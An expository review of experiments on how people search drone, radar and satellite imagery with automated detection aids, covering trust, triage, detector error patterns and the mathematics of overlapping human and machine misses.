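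Another comparison, using simulated drone video, also found that people detected more lost persons in still images than in video. But they also wrongly identified more objects, so they may only have become more willing to report a target. That may still be worthwhile in a rescue, where checking a false alarm is a small burden compared with leaving someone behind. Flying speed affected detection in both formats, but the benefit of still images did not vary with speed.

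The people in these experiments searched for lost persons, not military vehicles, and had no automatic cues, so the results don't establish whether still images would help someone check an aid's marks. Stills probably would make checking easier, since a box on a still image doesn't flicker or move. But they discard the movement that can reveal a vehicle, which Hild and colleagues' algorithm relied on.

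An aid can also track where a person has looked instead of detecting targets. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) describes one that combines a record of the person's gaze with earlier measurements of how well people see targets away from the centre of their gaze. In a simulated surveillance task with a slowly moving camera, it made people about one and a half times as efficient at finding and classifying targets. The aid does not need to recognise targets, so it can help with objects that no detector has been trained to find.

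Analysts working with stored video must first decide which recordings to watch. Wilson and Patel (2015), in *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics*, describe an Army evaluation of software that scores the quality of each recording. Experienced military analysts had ten minutes to find a target, searching either a whole collection of videos or the same collection with low-quality recordings filtered out.

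Working analysts found the main target in 80% of searches with the filter and 57% without it. Experiments with working analysts are rare in this field, but this one had too few participants for standard statistical tests. The published averages are consistent with 12 successes in 15 filtered searches and 8 in 14 unfiltered ones, so a few lucky searches could account for much of the difference.

Analysts took longer to find the target with the filter, an average of 6.0 minutes compared with 2.5. Wilson and Patel think this is because people without the filter found mainly the obvious targets. The averages include only successful searches, so a difficult target found after eight minutes with the filter raises that average, while a target missed without the filter has no effect on the other. A filter could also remove the only recording that shows a target.

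### Reliability and trust

Many researchers vary an aid's reliability to create different levels of trust, then study how trust affects people's decisions. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) checked whether varying reliability did create different levels of trust among 22 trained Army drone operators.

Each operator flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator. The main task was to search for an important person in a busy civilian area. A simulated aid also sent alerts giving the location of possible armoured personnel carriers, and the operator had to check each alert before it disappeared. The alerts were correct 90% of the time for half the operators and 70% of the time for the others.

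Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Operators with the better aid did agree more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. But these were single statements, and when enough statements are compared, some will differ by chance.

Wilson and colleagues planned to recruit 34 people but had a sample of only 22 because of the pandemic. They expected a difference of about one standard deviation between the groups and found less than a fifth of that. A study this small could have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that reliability has no influence on trust.

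One likely reason for the weak result is that a difference in reliability can be hard to notice. In ten alerts, one aid would have made one error and the other three. The alerts also belonged to a secondary task, and operators had to check every one anyway, so a false alert took up time but did not mislead them.

Fatigue may also have mattered. The operators took part in the evening, most after a duty day of more than 12 hours. In a further analysis, operators trusted the better aid more, and the difference was largest among the most tired. But this analysis split 22 operators across two aids and three levels of fatigue, with fewer than four people per group on average, so the finding is tentative and needs testing in a larger experiment.

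The study shows that experimenters cannot control users' trust in an aid just by setting its reliability. If they compare a 90% reliable aid with a 70% reliable one, they need to measure trust separately before attributing a difference in results to it. For search tasks, behaviour would be a better measure of trust than questionnaires. Wilson and colleagues recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions, but they report only the questionnaire answers.

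### Neural detectors on drones

The Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency have been developing detection software for small drones since 2019. According to *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025), soldiers still watched the video themselves in August 2025, searching large areas for long periods. The new software had not yet been fielded.

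In trials at Fort Irwin in California, the drone launched, flew to an area, searched it and reported the targets it detected without further human help. The detections appeared on a map soldiers already use. A squad leader called the system "a game changer", but Lafontaine gives no figures for how many targets soldiers found with or without it.

If soldiers see only the detections, they can reject false ones but cannot find targets the detector missed. Showing only the detections may still be better than having a tired soldier watch a small screen, or having nobody watch.

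*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) notes that a small drone's radio link may carry only a fraction of one video stream, and less when several drones share the link. The drone then has to select what to send, and the operator may never see what the drone's detector misses.

Darkness can make a detector miss every target. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three types of neural-network detector on two collections of aerial search-and-rescue imagery. Each detector kept the threshold chosen on clean images, as it would during a real mission. In low light, the hit rate fell to zero for all three on both collections, and a different threshold would not have helped. Real night-time drone imagery produced a similar failure.

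An operator cannot recognise this failure from the display, because the screen shows no boxes both when the ground is empty and when the detector has stopped finding people. The software could measure how dark the image is and warn the operator when a lack of boxes is not evidence that the ground is empty.

When the detector is unsure, the drone can gather more evidence. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system with two thresholds. When a detection scores above the higher one, the drone stops and alerts the operator. When it scores between the two, the drone scans around the object and sends an alert that expires if the operator is too busy to look. The lower threshold allows the system to alert the operator to weaker detections without stopping the drone for each one, but the operator can still miss a real target if the alert expires.

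Recent user studies don't always measure detection. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants reported a lower workload with an AI assistant and rated it highly for trust. The results consist of such ratings, which don't show whether the assistant helped participants find more casualties.

The most realistic recent trial used drone photographs rather than video. *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, by Kyaw Lin Htut, describes mine-survey teams from Norwegian People's Aid working in Ukraine. Without the software, staff go through the images frame by frame and mark every suspected mine. With it, a trained detection model proposes locations, and a person confirms each one, deletes it or marks it as suspect.

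For about six weeks in 2025, one team worked with the detector and another without it. The team with the detector identified more than twice as much confirmed hazardous land per hour of staff time. The hazardous share of its assigned area was also as much as 2.85 times the other team's, which Kyaw Lin Htut treats as a sign of greater accuracy.

However, the teams surveyed different villages. A team sent to more heavily mined villages would score higher on both measures even if it overlooked more mines. With only one team in each condition, differences in skill could also explain the result. In addition, the team without the detector had lost a tool that all the organisation's other survey teams were using. Giving several teams the same recorded images, with and without the detector's marks, would remove the differences between villages without sending anyone back to a minefield.

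## Searching with a trained neural detector

A few experiments have shown people the same images with and without marks made by a working neural network. The networks date from 2017 to 2020, and detectors have improved since, so the accuracy figures are less useful today than the evidence of how people used the marks.

### Armed people in rendered scenes

Deza, working with Amit Surana and Miguel Eckstein, asked 120 observers to find people carrying weapons in computer-rendered outdoor scenes. Each scene contained 20 people, at most three of them armed, and more than a third of the scenes had no armed person. Observers worked in 20-minute sessions and were told to get through as many scenes as they could without rushing. After each scene, they saw the empty background with a box at each of the 20 positions and clicked where they thought an armed person had stood.

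The aid was Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. It drew red boxes around people it classified as armed and blue boxes around those it classified as unarmed. The researchers discarded any box with a score below 0.8, so some people had no box. They chose a good but imperfect detector so that some observers would do better than it and others worse.

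People get better at a search task with practice, which can look like help from an aid. Each observer therefore completed two sessions, in one of four groups. One group of 30 worked alone both times, and another had the aid both times. A third group had the aid only in the second session, and the fourth had it only in the first. If people who gain the aid improve more than people who work alone twice, practice cannot explain the difference.

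Deza also divided the observers by ability, counting those whose first-session hit rate was above the detector's as stronger and the rest as weaker. The table gives results for the scenes with the smallest figures, which were the hardest. The hit rates and false-alarm rates are estimated from the published averages.

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger observers alone | 2.84 | 85% | 3.4% |
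| Stronger observers with detector | 3.13 | 88% | 2.6% |
| Weaker observers alone | 2.42 | 72% | 3.4% |
| Weaker observers with detector | 2.62 | 73% | 2.3% |
| Detector alone | 2.78 | 79% | 2.5% |

Weaker observers did worse with the detector than the detector did alone. They could have matched its score by clicking on every red box and nothing else. They had some reason not to, since by the same estimates about two in five red boxes were on unarmed people. Nearly all of their improvement came from fewer false reports, and they found hardly any more armed people.

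The evidence that the aid raised sensitivity is weaker than it looks in the table. In the second session, d′ did not differ significantly between people who had just gained the aid and people who were again working alone, or between people who kept the aid and people who lost it. These are the fairest comparisons because both groups had had the same amount of practice. But after the split by ability, each group had only about 15 people, too few to reliably detect a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 in d′.

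The fall in false alarms is better supported, because it was statistically significant for both stronger and weaker observers. In the second session, stronger observers who now had the aid wrongly reported about 1.8% of unarmed people, compared with 3.7% for those still working without it.

Deza concludes that only the stronger observers performed better than the detector. That is partly a result of how the groups were formed, since observers counted as stronger if their hit rate in the first session was higher than the detector's. Luck in that session will have put some observers in the wrong group. The averages include that session, so they exaggerate the gap between the groups. The aided weaker observers were only 0.16 below the detector, and the paper reports no significance test for that difference.

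Weaker observers may also have used the aid to save time. They spent less time on each scene with the aid than without it. In aided sessions, they averaged 9 seconds per scene, compared with 14 for stronger observers. This was a reasonable way to use the boxes, since the instructions asked for both speed and accuracy.

### Where the observers looked

Deza used an eye tracker to determine whether observers had looked at the armed people they failed to report. With the aid, observers typically looked at an armed person by their third fixation. Yet the share of armed people they never looked at did not change significantly. Among weaker observers, the share they looked at but misjudged fell, but the drop was just short of statistical significance.

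The boxes therefore seem to have helped people spot some targets sooner, but not to have helped them spot many they would otherwise have missed. There is also no sign that the boxes made people neglect the rest of the scene. But any neglect would show up in the results for armed people whom the detector failed to mark in red, and the paper does not report those results separately.

This detector was also easier to work with than most. It never put a box where there was no person, so every mistake was about someone whose hands the observer could check. A detector searching real terrain also marks rocks and shadows. Most aids mark only suspected targets, but this detector's blue boxes also gave observers evidence that someone was unarmed, which may be why false alarms fell.

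### Mountain rescuers and drone photographs

False reports became more common in a test on real terrain. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, staged searches in rocky Mediterranean country, with volunteers posing as lost people. Drones photographed the volunteers from a height of 50 metres, and forty-eight mountain rescuers, from ordinary members to qualified experts, searched the photographs for them.

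Each rescuer searched four sets of 40 to 50 photographs, with a person in only three to five photographs per set. Two of the sets had boxes from a neural network, and which two varied between rescuers.

The rescuers found 66% of the people when searching without boxes and 72% when searching with them. With the boxes, they also took 18.5 minutes per set instead of 25. But the network by itself had marked 90% of the people.

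The share of the rescuers' marks that were correct fell from 53% without boxes to 46% with them. Gotovac and colleagues write in their conclusion that this share improved, which contradicts their results. For every 100 people to be found, the boxes led to about six more finds and 26 more false marks. The rescuers may therefore have found more people partly because they were more willing to mark things.

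The formula for the team hit rate shows why the rescuers found fewer people than the network did. Their total of 72% means they confirmed at most 80% of the people the network had marked, and that upper limit assumes they found nobody outside the boxes. Most of the people they missed therefore had a box around them. Half of the rescuers missed a marked person at the very edge of a photograph. When a photograph contained two marked people, rescuers often reported only one.

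The network drew many false boxes, and someone who has just dismissed a long run of boxes on stones may dismiss the next one too quickly. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) say that experts also tend to reject boxes as a form of help, and they propose graded highlights instead.

The network still needed the rescuers to screen out its false boxes, because a rescue team would otherwise have had to visit every one. But the rescuers may not have done this very efficiently. In earlier tests of a related network from the same group, about 35% of the boxes were correct. If this network was similar, the rescuers gave up 18 percentage points of the hit rate to raise the share of correct marks by 11 points, which few people running a search would accept.

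The study also contains some of the best evidence that a real detector's boxes can make searchers miss an unmarked target. In one photograph, the network marked one person and missed another. Of the rescuers who saw the photograph without boxes, 44% found the second person, compared with 19% of those who saw it with boxes. Both groups searched the same photograph, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap.

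However, only about 24 rescuers saw the photograph in each form. Gotovac and colleagues singled it out because rescuers with boxes had done so badly on it, so the typical loss is probably smaller. Across the whole set containing this photograph, rescuers without boxes found 76% of the people, and those with boxes found 63%. In another set, those without boxes found 54% and those with boxes found 72%. A single average of the aid's effect would hide this variation between places.

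### Missile sites in southeastern China

People could still search the whole picture in those experiments, but not in the best-known study of a neural network in imagery analysis. According to SpaceNews, a computer at the University of Missouri searched about 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile sites in 42 minutes and located them with the same 90% accuracy as human analysts.

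Both figures measure human performance. Four novices took an average of 42 minutes to review the candidates that the software had already picked out, and the 90% is the score for their final answers. The software needed up to six hours of processing for each of ten areas, after about eight hours of preparing the images.

The Missouri researchers trained a network on pictures of 94 Chinese missile sites outside the search area and of ground a few kilometres from each site. They rotated and shifted these pictures to produce several million training examples. The network then scored about 19.7 million overlapping squares of satellite imagery, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 99%. Another program grouped neighbouring detections, dropped isolated ones and ranked the groups. The remaining groups amounted to about 0.15% of the search area.

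Reviewers saw the candidates one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and pressed a key to accept or reject each. They never looked at the other 99.85%. This is triage, in which software selects what people see, whereas a cueing aid shows them the whole image. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether boxes distract people from unmarked targets.

In triage, reviewers can't find a target that the software leaves out, so the team hit rate is the software's hit rate multiplied by the share of correct candidates that reviewers accept. The area contained 16 missile sites, and the software passed 15 of them (94%) to the reviewers. The novices accepted about 92% of those, which gives a team hit rate of 86%. They also accepted three false candidates in total. Two experienced reviewers accepted all 15 sites and no false candidates.

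The network had detected the sixteenth site with a score of 99.999%, but the grouping program discarded it because no neighbouring square had also scored highly. The rule was meant to spare reviewers false candidates, but here it removed a real site that they had no way to recover.

For comparison, three students searched the whole area by eye. They had 500 to 900 hours of experience with satellite imagery, but none with missile sites. They took 60 hours on average. Their overall accuracy, which combines the hit rate with the share of reports that are correct, was 90%, the same as the novices'.

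The saving is probably too large to be explained by the fact that different people used the two methods. The accuracy comparison is much less reliable because it rests on 16 sites and a handful of people. One of the two experienced reviewers was also on the research team and had prepared the briefing on how to recognise the sites.

Missile sites of this kind suit a detector well because they stay in one place, can be more than 100 metres across, and usually have launch pads arranged in a ring. The centre's director, Curt Davis, told SpaceNews that North Korea's mobile launchers are a harder problem because they can hide in a cave and come out only to fire. The radar experiments of the 1990s used targets of that type.

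Besides saving time, triage may help people by making targets less rare in what they review. The full area had about one missile site for every 5,600 square kilometres, whereas the candidate set had about one for every nine candidates. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation (2024)* reports that people labelling solar panels in aerial images did worse where panels were scarce. Reviewers who see a real target every few minutes should be less prone to the low-prevalence effect than searchers who may go hours without one. The Missouri study did not test this separately.

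### What a network found that volunteers missed

If software triage is to replace a first search by people, it should find at least some of what people overlook. *SaRNet* (Thoreau and Wilson, 2021) offers some evidence from the three-week search for a paraglider pilot who disappeared in the mountains of the western United States. More than 500 volunteers drew boxes around anything in satellite images that might be the missing wing. Other volunteers checked the boxes against older images of the same ground, and the most promising locations went to search teams.

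Thoreau and Wilson later assembled 2,552 of these images with the volunteers' boxes and trained Faster R-CNN detectors on 70% of them. When they tested the detectors on images held back from training, some apparent false alarms turned out to be plausible objects that the volunteers had not marked, so the volunteers and the detectors had missed partly different objects.

These objects resembled a wing. There was only one real wing to find, so the result does not mean that the detector would have found the pilot sooner. The published examples are also a small selection. The best version of the detector found, on average, only 42% of the objects that volunteers had marked, across thresholds that produced up to 20 detections per square kilometre.

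Thoreau and Wilson plot the hit rate against the number of detections per square kilometre, which helps a search coordinator choose a threshold to suit the number of people available to check detections. They also mention that volunteers found checking boxes less tiring than searching, but this is anecdotal, and nobody tested how well the volunteers would have done with the detector's boxes.

Rescue services have since used software in this way. Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues (2021), in *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*, describe a search in Poland in which software screened 782 drone photographs and people checked its detections. The search located the missing person after about four and a half hours. Uploading, processing and checking the 121 photographs from the flight over that person took less than six minutes.

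DroneXL (2026) reports a rescue in the Australian mountains that began when software flagged a shape as having about a 35% probability of being a person. A pilot flew over and confirmed it. With a threshold of 0.8, like the one in Deza's experiment, the software would not have drawn a box around the shape. Scores from different detectors are not directly comparable, but the case shows how a strict threshold can hide a target that would have been easy to check.

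Successful rescues cannot establish how often the method works, because a failed search looks the same whether the software missed the person or the team searched the wrong area.

### Automated analysis in 2026

Military and intelligence agencies are now adopting detectors on a much larger scale. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, a US military AI chief told Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Vance (2026) reports in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is looking for commercial AI that can detect changes on the ground worldwide.

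Pierson wants the United States to go further and make machine detection the default. Analysts would scan imagery by hand only when they could justify it, and would spend their time interpreting what the software found. Pierson argues that the technology is ready and that institutions are holding it back. Analysts are personally accountable for their judgments, and they have little official guidance on how to use a detector's confidence score. Some also worry about the value of their expertise if software scans all the imagery first.

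People can benefit less from an aid when they worry about how using it looks to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption (2025)*, workers did a task unrelated to overhead imagery with an AI that was right 85% of the time. Every worker improved with its recommendations. But when others could see them relying on it, about a quarter of the workers who would otherwise have outperformed the AI alone failed to do so. Analysts might behave similarly if their supervisors can see every box they accept from the detector.

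Pierson proposes triage on a national scale. The Missouri results support this for large, fixed sites. For small or mobile targets, the case for it depends on how many targets the detector misses and how often analysts wrongly reject the ones it finds. Experiments with current detectors have hardly begun to measure either.

Much of the recent research with human participants has had other aims. *Psych-Occlusion (2024)* collected data from unaided online workers who searched aerial images for partly hidden people, then used the data to train a detector. In the 2026 trial of a vision-language model, which interprets both pictures and text, seven participants monitored a simulated drone mission for about five minutes. According to *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, the assistant explains the state of the mission and suggests what to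 do, so even a larger trial of this kind would provide little evidence about visual search.

Tests of detectors alone give a reason to seek better evidence before analysts stop scanning imagery themselves. *AegisBench* reports that when weather or light deteriorates, detectors mostly stop finding people, but the boxes they still draw tend to be in the right place. The accuracy of those boxes would therefore not warn an analyst that the detector was missing people.

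An agency could look for such failures by having analysts search a random sample of the imagery that the detector rejected. But when targets are rare, the sample has to be very large to be likely to include a missed one. In the Missouri study, a 1% sample of the rejected area would have had about a 1% chance of including the missing site. The agency would detect a drop in the hit rate much sooner by testing the detector on images with known targets, taken in the same light and weather.

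## Detector errors that are hard to explain and unlike human errors

When a detector leaves a truck unmarked in an open field, the error may puzzle an analyst both because the truck was easy to see and because nothing in the picture explains why the detector missed it. These two properties cause different problems, though people tend not to distinguish them when they call an error strange.

An error is opaque if the user cannot tell its cause from the image or the aid's output. An error counts as being on an easy image if most people doing the task would have avoided it. An error can have either property without the other.

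| | Easy for a person | Hard for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent cause | A detector trained only on tanks and trucks leaves a missile launcher in the open unmarked | A detector misses a dark truck in deep shadow |
| Opaque cause | A detector marks one of two similar trucks parked side by side | A detector marks one of many similar bright patches in a radar image |

An analyst can reject a false cue on a haystack just by recognizing the haystack. Knowing why the detector made the mistake is more useful for the next image, because it helps the analyst guess where else the detector will go wrong.

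Detectors made errors on easy images even before they used neural networks. The 1997 radar algorithm made such errors on open ground, where every observer still found the launcher. An engineer could explain that algorithm's errors, but there is often no such explanation for the errors of trained detectors.

### How training produces these errors

A network in training can learn any pattern that helps it match the boxes people drew, whether or not a person would count that pattern as part of the target. If most tanks in the training pictures stand on churned-up mud, the network can learn to use mud as evidence of a tank, which researchers call shortcut learning. A test on more pictures from the same source won't expose the problem, because those tanks also stand on mud, but the detector may later miss a tank on a clean road.

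A network may also take a shortcut by relying on fine surface texture where a person would rely on the outline. This often works because the surface of a vehicle differs from that of grass or sand. But snow, a tarpaulin, a new camera or heavier image compression can change the texture while leaving the outline intact. The network may then lack the evidence it learned to use, even though the analyst can still see a truck.

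A detector can only give the labels it was trained to give, so it will either leave an unfamiliar object, such as a new type of launcher, unmarked or label it as something similar. The cause of this error is clear to anyone who knows the list of labels, but analysts may not have seen it.

Some causes of detector error also affect people. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) lists poor light, motion blur, camouflage, unusual viewpoints, partly hidden objects and small, distant ones among the conditions that make detection harder for neural networks. In a study by Rhodes and colleagues, online workers searching satellite images also struggled with small targets. In a second experiment, workers did worse when the target was unclear or differed in colour from the example they had been given. A blurred target also gives a detector less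 evidence, but an unusual colour should matter only if the training pictures lacked it.

People also draw the boxes used in training. If they overlook small vehicles in deep shadow, the network learns to leave such vehicles unmarked. This makes its misses more like human ones.

Rajalingham et al. (2018), in *Large scale, high resolution comparison of the core visual object recognition*, note that networks tend to confuse the same pairs of objects as people and other primates do. But some distortions reduce networks' accuracy far more than people's, and so do adversarial images, which someone has altered deliberately to cause an error. The person altering the image usually calculates which small changes to the pixels will move the network's score most, and other people may not notice these changes. An opponent who could experiment on a similar detector might look for a paint pattern with the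 same effect. If the pattern worked, the detector would make errors on the vehicles that matter most.

### Giant toothbrushes and a keyboard

People make some mistakes that networks avoid. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017), Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues asked 60 observers to search computer-rendered scenes for everyday objects, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. Each observer saw 42 scenes for one second each. Half contained the target, and in a third of those the researchers had enlarged it to three or four times its normal size without changing anything else.

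Observers missed oversized targets more often than normal-sized ones, although a larger target ought to be easier to find. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.09 for normal targets to 1.68 for oversized ones. They had usually looked in the right place. When their gaze landed on or very near the target, they missed 24% of the oversized targets and 12% of the normal ones.

When the researchers enlarged the whole scene, so that the toothbrush was just as big on the screen but in proportion to the sink, observers found it almost every time. This showed that the toothbrush's size on the screen had not caused the misses.

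Eckstein and colleagues then tested three neural detectors on 12 of these scenes and 31 others. The detectors' scores for the targets did not fall when the targets were too large. The researchers think people miss oversized objects because they use the rest of the scene to judge how large the target should be and quickly dismiss anything of the wrong size, a habit that normally helps them.

The detectors did not rule out objects that were the wrong size for their surroundings. Faster R-CNN, which Deza later used in the search for armed people, gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was about five times as large as the hand. A separate group of 60 observers rarely made such mistakes, even with one second per picture. The researchers chose these pictures because the detector had failed on them, so the results don't show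 how common such errors are.

An analyst with several minutes to search an image would probably find a giant toothbrush. Even in the experiment, the effect had shrunk by the last of the five blocks of trials, as observers learned to expect odd sizes. Expectations about a scene help people avoid some false reports but also cause some misses. A detector without those expectations is more prone to such false reports and less prone to such misses.

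This difference may be smaller in overhead imagery. Rhodes and colleagues point out that aerial images lack the familiar sizes and viewpoints people rely on. Software, though, often has data on how much ground each pixel covers, and could reject a "car" 20 metres long. This simple rule might remove some of a detector's oddest false cues before an analyst sees them.

### Easy pictures and current models

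That experiment is nine years old, and the detectors it tested are even older. For current systems, the closest evidence comes from language models that can also interpret pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 such models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

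The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They succeeded on an average of 86% of the groups of four variants when they had to answer every variant correctly four times. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second model that repeated the work put the share of visual errors at 72%.

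When Kelly and colleagues raised one model's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of visual groups it answered consistently rose only from 67% to 70%, while the share of mathematical and algorithmic groups rose from 55% to 98%.

The error rates don't transfer to a detector trained to find vehicles from overhead, because these are question-answering models and most of the pictures were computer-generated. The pattern of errors is more informative, especially for predicting when a system will fail.

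For each of the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. The model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts, so a user who saw those answers would have had no warning about the fourth. If detectors behave similarly, an analyst who has watched one mark a dozen trucks correctly can't assume that it will mark the next one.

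The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of people around a parked aircraft with its access panels open. Three leading models each answered on all three attempts that the people were visitors, when the open panels showed that they were crew preparing the aircraft. Elorian picked its examples to illustrate failures, but together with the results from Kelly and colleagues, they are a reason to doubt that a second detector would catch most of the first one's errors.

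Kelly and colleagues found that people were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%), while the models scored 83% and 98% respectively. These results don't establish that models are bad at whatever people find easy, because the study kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and the people and models answered partly different sets of questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is also selective, with 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people. Such collections are good evidence that models still make errors on easy pictures, but they don't reliably show how often this happens in ordinary use.

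A fairer comparison would also include pictures that are hard for people. *StateSight* (2026) partly does this for spatial puzzles about objects. Thirty adults answered 60 questions, so the researchers could separate the questions that only the models got wrong from those that both people and models got wrong. To learn the same about a recognition aid, analysts and a detector would have to search the same overhead images independently.

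### The mathematics of error overlap

If a person and a detector fail on different images, each can make up for the other's misses. Two searchers who are each right 80% of the time can make a very good team, but if they fail on the same images, the second adds little. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that computer aids and their users need to be assessed together as one system, and error overlap is a large part of the reason.

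Let m₁ be the share of targets that the person misses when searching alone, and m₂ the share that the aid misses. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, both searchers will miss m₁m₂ of the targets. Overlap adds a second term:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂)]

ρ is the correlation between the person's scores and the aid's scores, where each target is scored 1 if missed and 0 if not. The square root is the product of the two sets of scores' standard deviations, so the whole second term is their covariance.

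If the person and the aid each miss 20% of the targets, the formula gives the share missed by both as 4% plus 16% times ρ. That share is 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1, in which case the aid finds nothing that the person missed. The correlation can also be negative. At −0.25, the lowest value possible with these miss rates, the person and the aid never miss the same target.

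When a person and an aid have different miss rates, ρ can't reach 1, and a moderate value can be misleading. If a person misses 32% of targets, as the workers tested by Rhodes and colleagues did, and an aid misses 10%, the highest possible ρ is about 0.49. At a ρ of 0.4, the person would miss 88% of the targets that the aid misses.

The formula assumes that the person searches as thoroughly as they would alone, but they may not when there are boxes on the screen. If the person misses 70% of the targets that the aid leaves unmarked, the team misses 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% of all targets. That is still better than the 20% that either would miss alone. But with unrelated errors and a full search, the team would have missed only 4%, so the less thorough search eliminates ten of the 16 percentage points that the team could have gained. If the person also wrongly rejects 5% of the aid's correct cues,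 the team misses another 4% of all targets, for a total of 18%.

The table shows what happens if the person accepts every correct cue and skips half of the unmarked area, chosen without regard to where the targets are.

| Correlation (ρ) | Share of unmarked targets missed in a full search | All targets lost, full search | All targets lost, half skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
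| 0 | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Skipping the areas a detector leaves unmarked does the most harm when the detector and the analyst tend to miss different targets, because the analyst would have found most of the unmarked targets by looking. A detector whose misses are easy for people to see is therefore potentially the most useful, but analysts also lose the most by searching carelessly when they use it.

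Results from people using the aid can't show why they missed targets the detector left unmarked. Someone who misses 70% of these targets may have searched carefully but found the same targets hard that the detector did, which in this example would mean a ρ of about 0.63. Or the person's errors may be unrelated to the detector's, and the person may have skipped most of the picture. An agency would need a better detector in the first case and better searching in the second, and only unaided searches of the same images can show which case applies.

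When a simulated aid leaves targets unmarked at random, its misses have a correlation (ρ) of about 0 with the analyst's misses. A team using a real detector with a higher ρ will miss more targets than such a simulation suggests, even if everyone searches just as carefully.

A matching formula applies to false alarms, and its ρ can be quite different from the one for misses. Few measurements of ρ exist. Weber's infrared results suggest that the algorithm and people overlapped considerably in their misses but much less in their false alarms, which the algorithm made far more often.

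The results from Kelly and colleagues give a rough estimate of ρ for current models. Four people answered the original question in each group. The models averaged 89% on the 86 questions that all four people got right and 93% on the 50 that three of the four got right, which gives a ρ of about −0.03, or practically zero. However, Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that two or more of the four people got wrong, and shared errors would have been most likely to appear on those questions. With small, blurred vehicles in overhead images, ρ is probably well above zero.

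### Catching odd errors and losing trust

An odd false cue is easier to catch than an odd miss. A box around a haystack draws the analyst's attention to the haystack. A truck that the detector misses in an open field is just as easy to recognise, but nothing directs the analyst to it, so only someone who is still searching the imagery will catch the error.

Müller tested how people judge the two kinds of miss when they can see them. In each of three experiments, 33 laypeople rated a supposed AI that had to find people near railway tracks. They watched 48 sequences of ten images, with each original image beside a copy in which Müller had placed red patches by hand over the people the AI had supposedly found. In some sequences, people who were small, faint, partly hidden or in unusual postures had no patches, which Müller calls plausible misses. In other sequences, used in the first experiment,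 people in plain view had no patches.

Participants in that experiment rated the AI 95.0 out of 100 when it found everyone, 66.2 after plausible misses and 53.9 after implausible ones, in which it missed someone obvious. They took the difficulty of the image into account, but even plausible misses lowered the rating by about 29 points.

Some of the 12 points may be unrelated to how visible the person was. In plausible misses, the person was often far away at first and appeared larger as the train approached, so the AI seemed to need a little more time. In implausible misses, the AI often lost someone it had already marked, which Müller notes may look odd in itself. A box that flickers on and off in drone video might make the same bad impression, even if the detector's results are good overall.

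Danger also strongly influenced the ratings, although Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge it. In the first experiment, the rating was 36.3 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 81.9 when the person was distant and off the tracks. Missing an easy-to-see person on the tracks close to the train scored slightly better, at 44.9. The scenes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people cared more about the error's possible consequences than about how excusable it was. Analysts might similarly lose more confidence in a detector after it misses one launcher than after it misses ten trucks.

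Participants did not have to find the errors while doing a job of their own, so the ratings don't measure how many errors people would catch. They may not predict harm to performance either. In Müller's experiments, a false highlight lowered the rating by about 16 points by itself, but by only about 6 when the AI had also missed someone. By contrast, Müller describes an earlier fault-finding task in which the two errors together harmed performance more than the sum of their separate effects.

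In a 2006 study that Müller cites, Madhavan and colleagues had participants look for targets with an aid that made its errors either on easy trials or on difficult ones. Participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials. They also became more willing to report targets and performed worse overall. A second experiment produced the same pattern, and it made little difference whether the easy errors were misses or false alarms.

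The participants' reasoning makes sense for a human colleague, since nobody would ask someone who can't find a truck in an open field to find one under trees. It applies to the aid only if the aid finds the same images hard as a person does. If ρ, the correlation between what each finds hard, is near zero, a failure on an easy image is little evidence of how the aid will do on hard ones, where the person needs help most.

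In a fault-diagnosis task, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures changed people's trust in the aid and their tendency to over-rely on it more than its correct recommendations did. A few odd errors could therefore offset a long run of good results.

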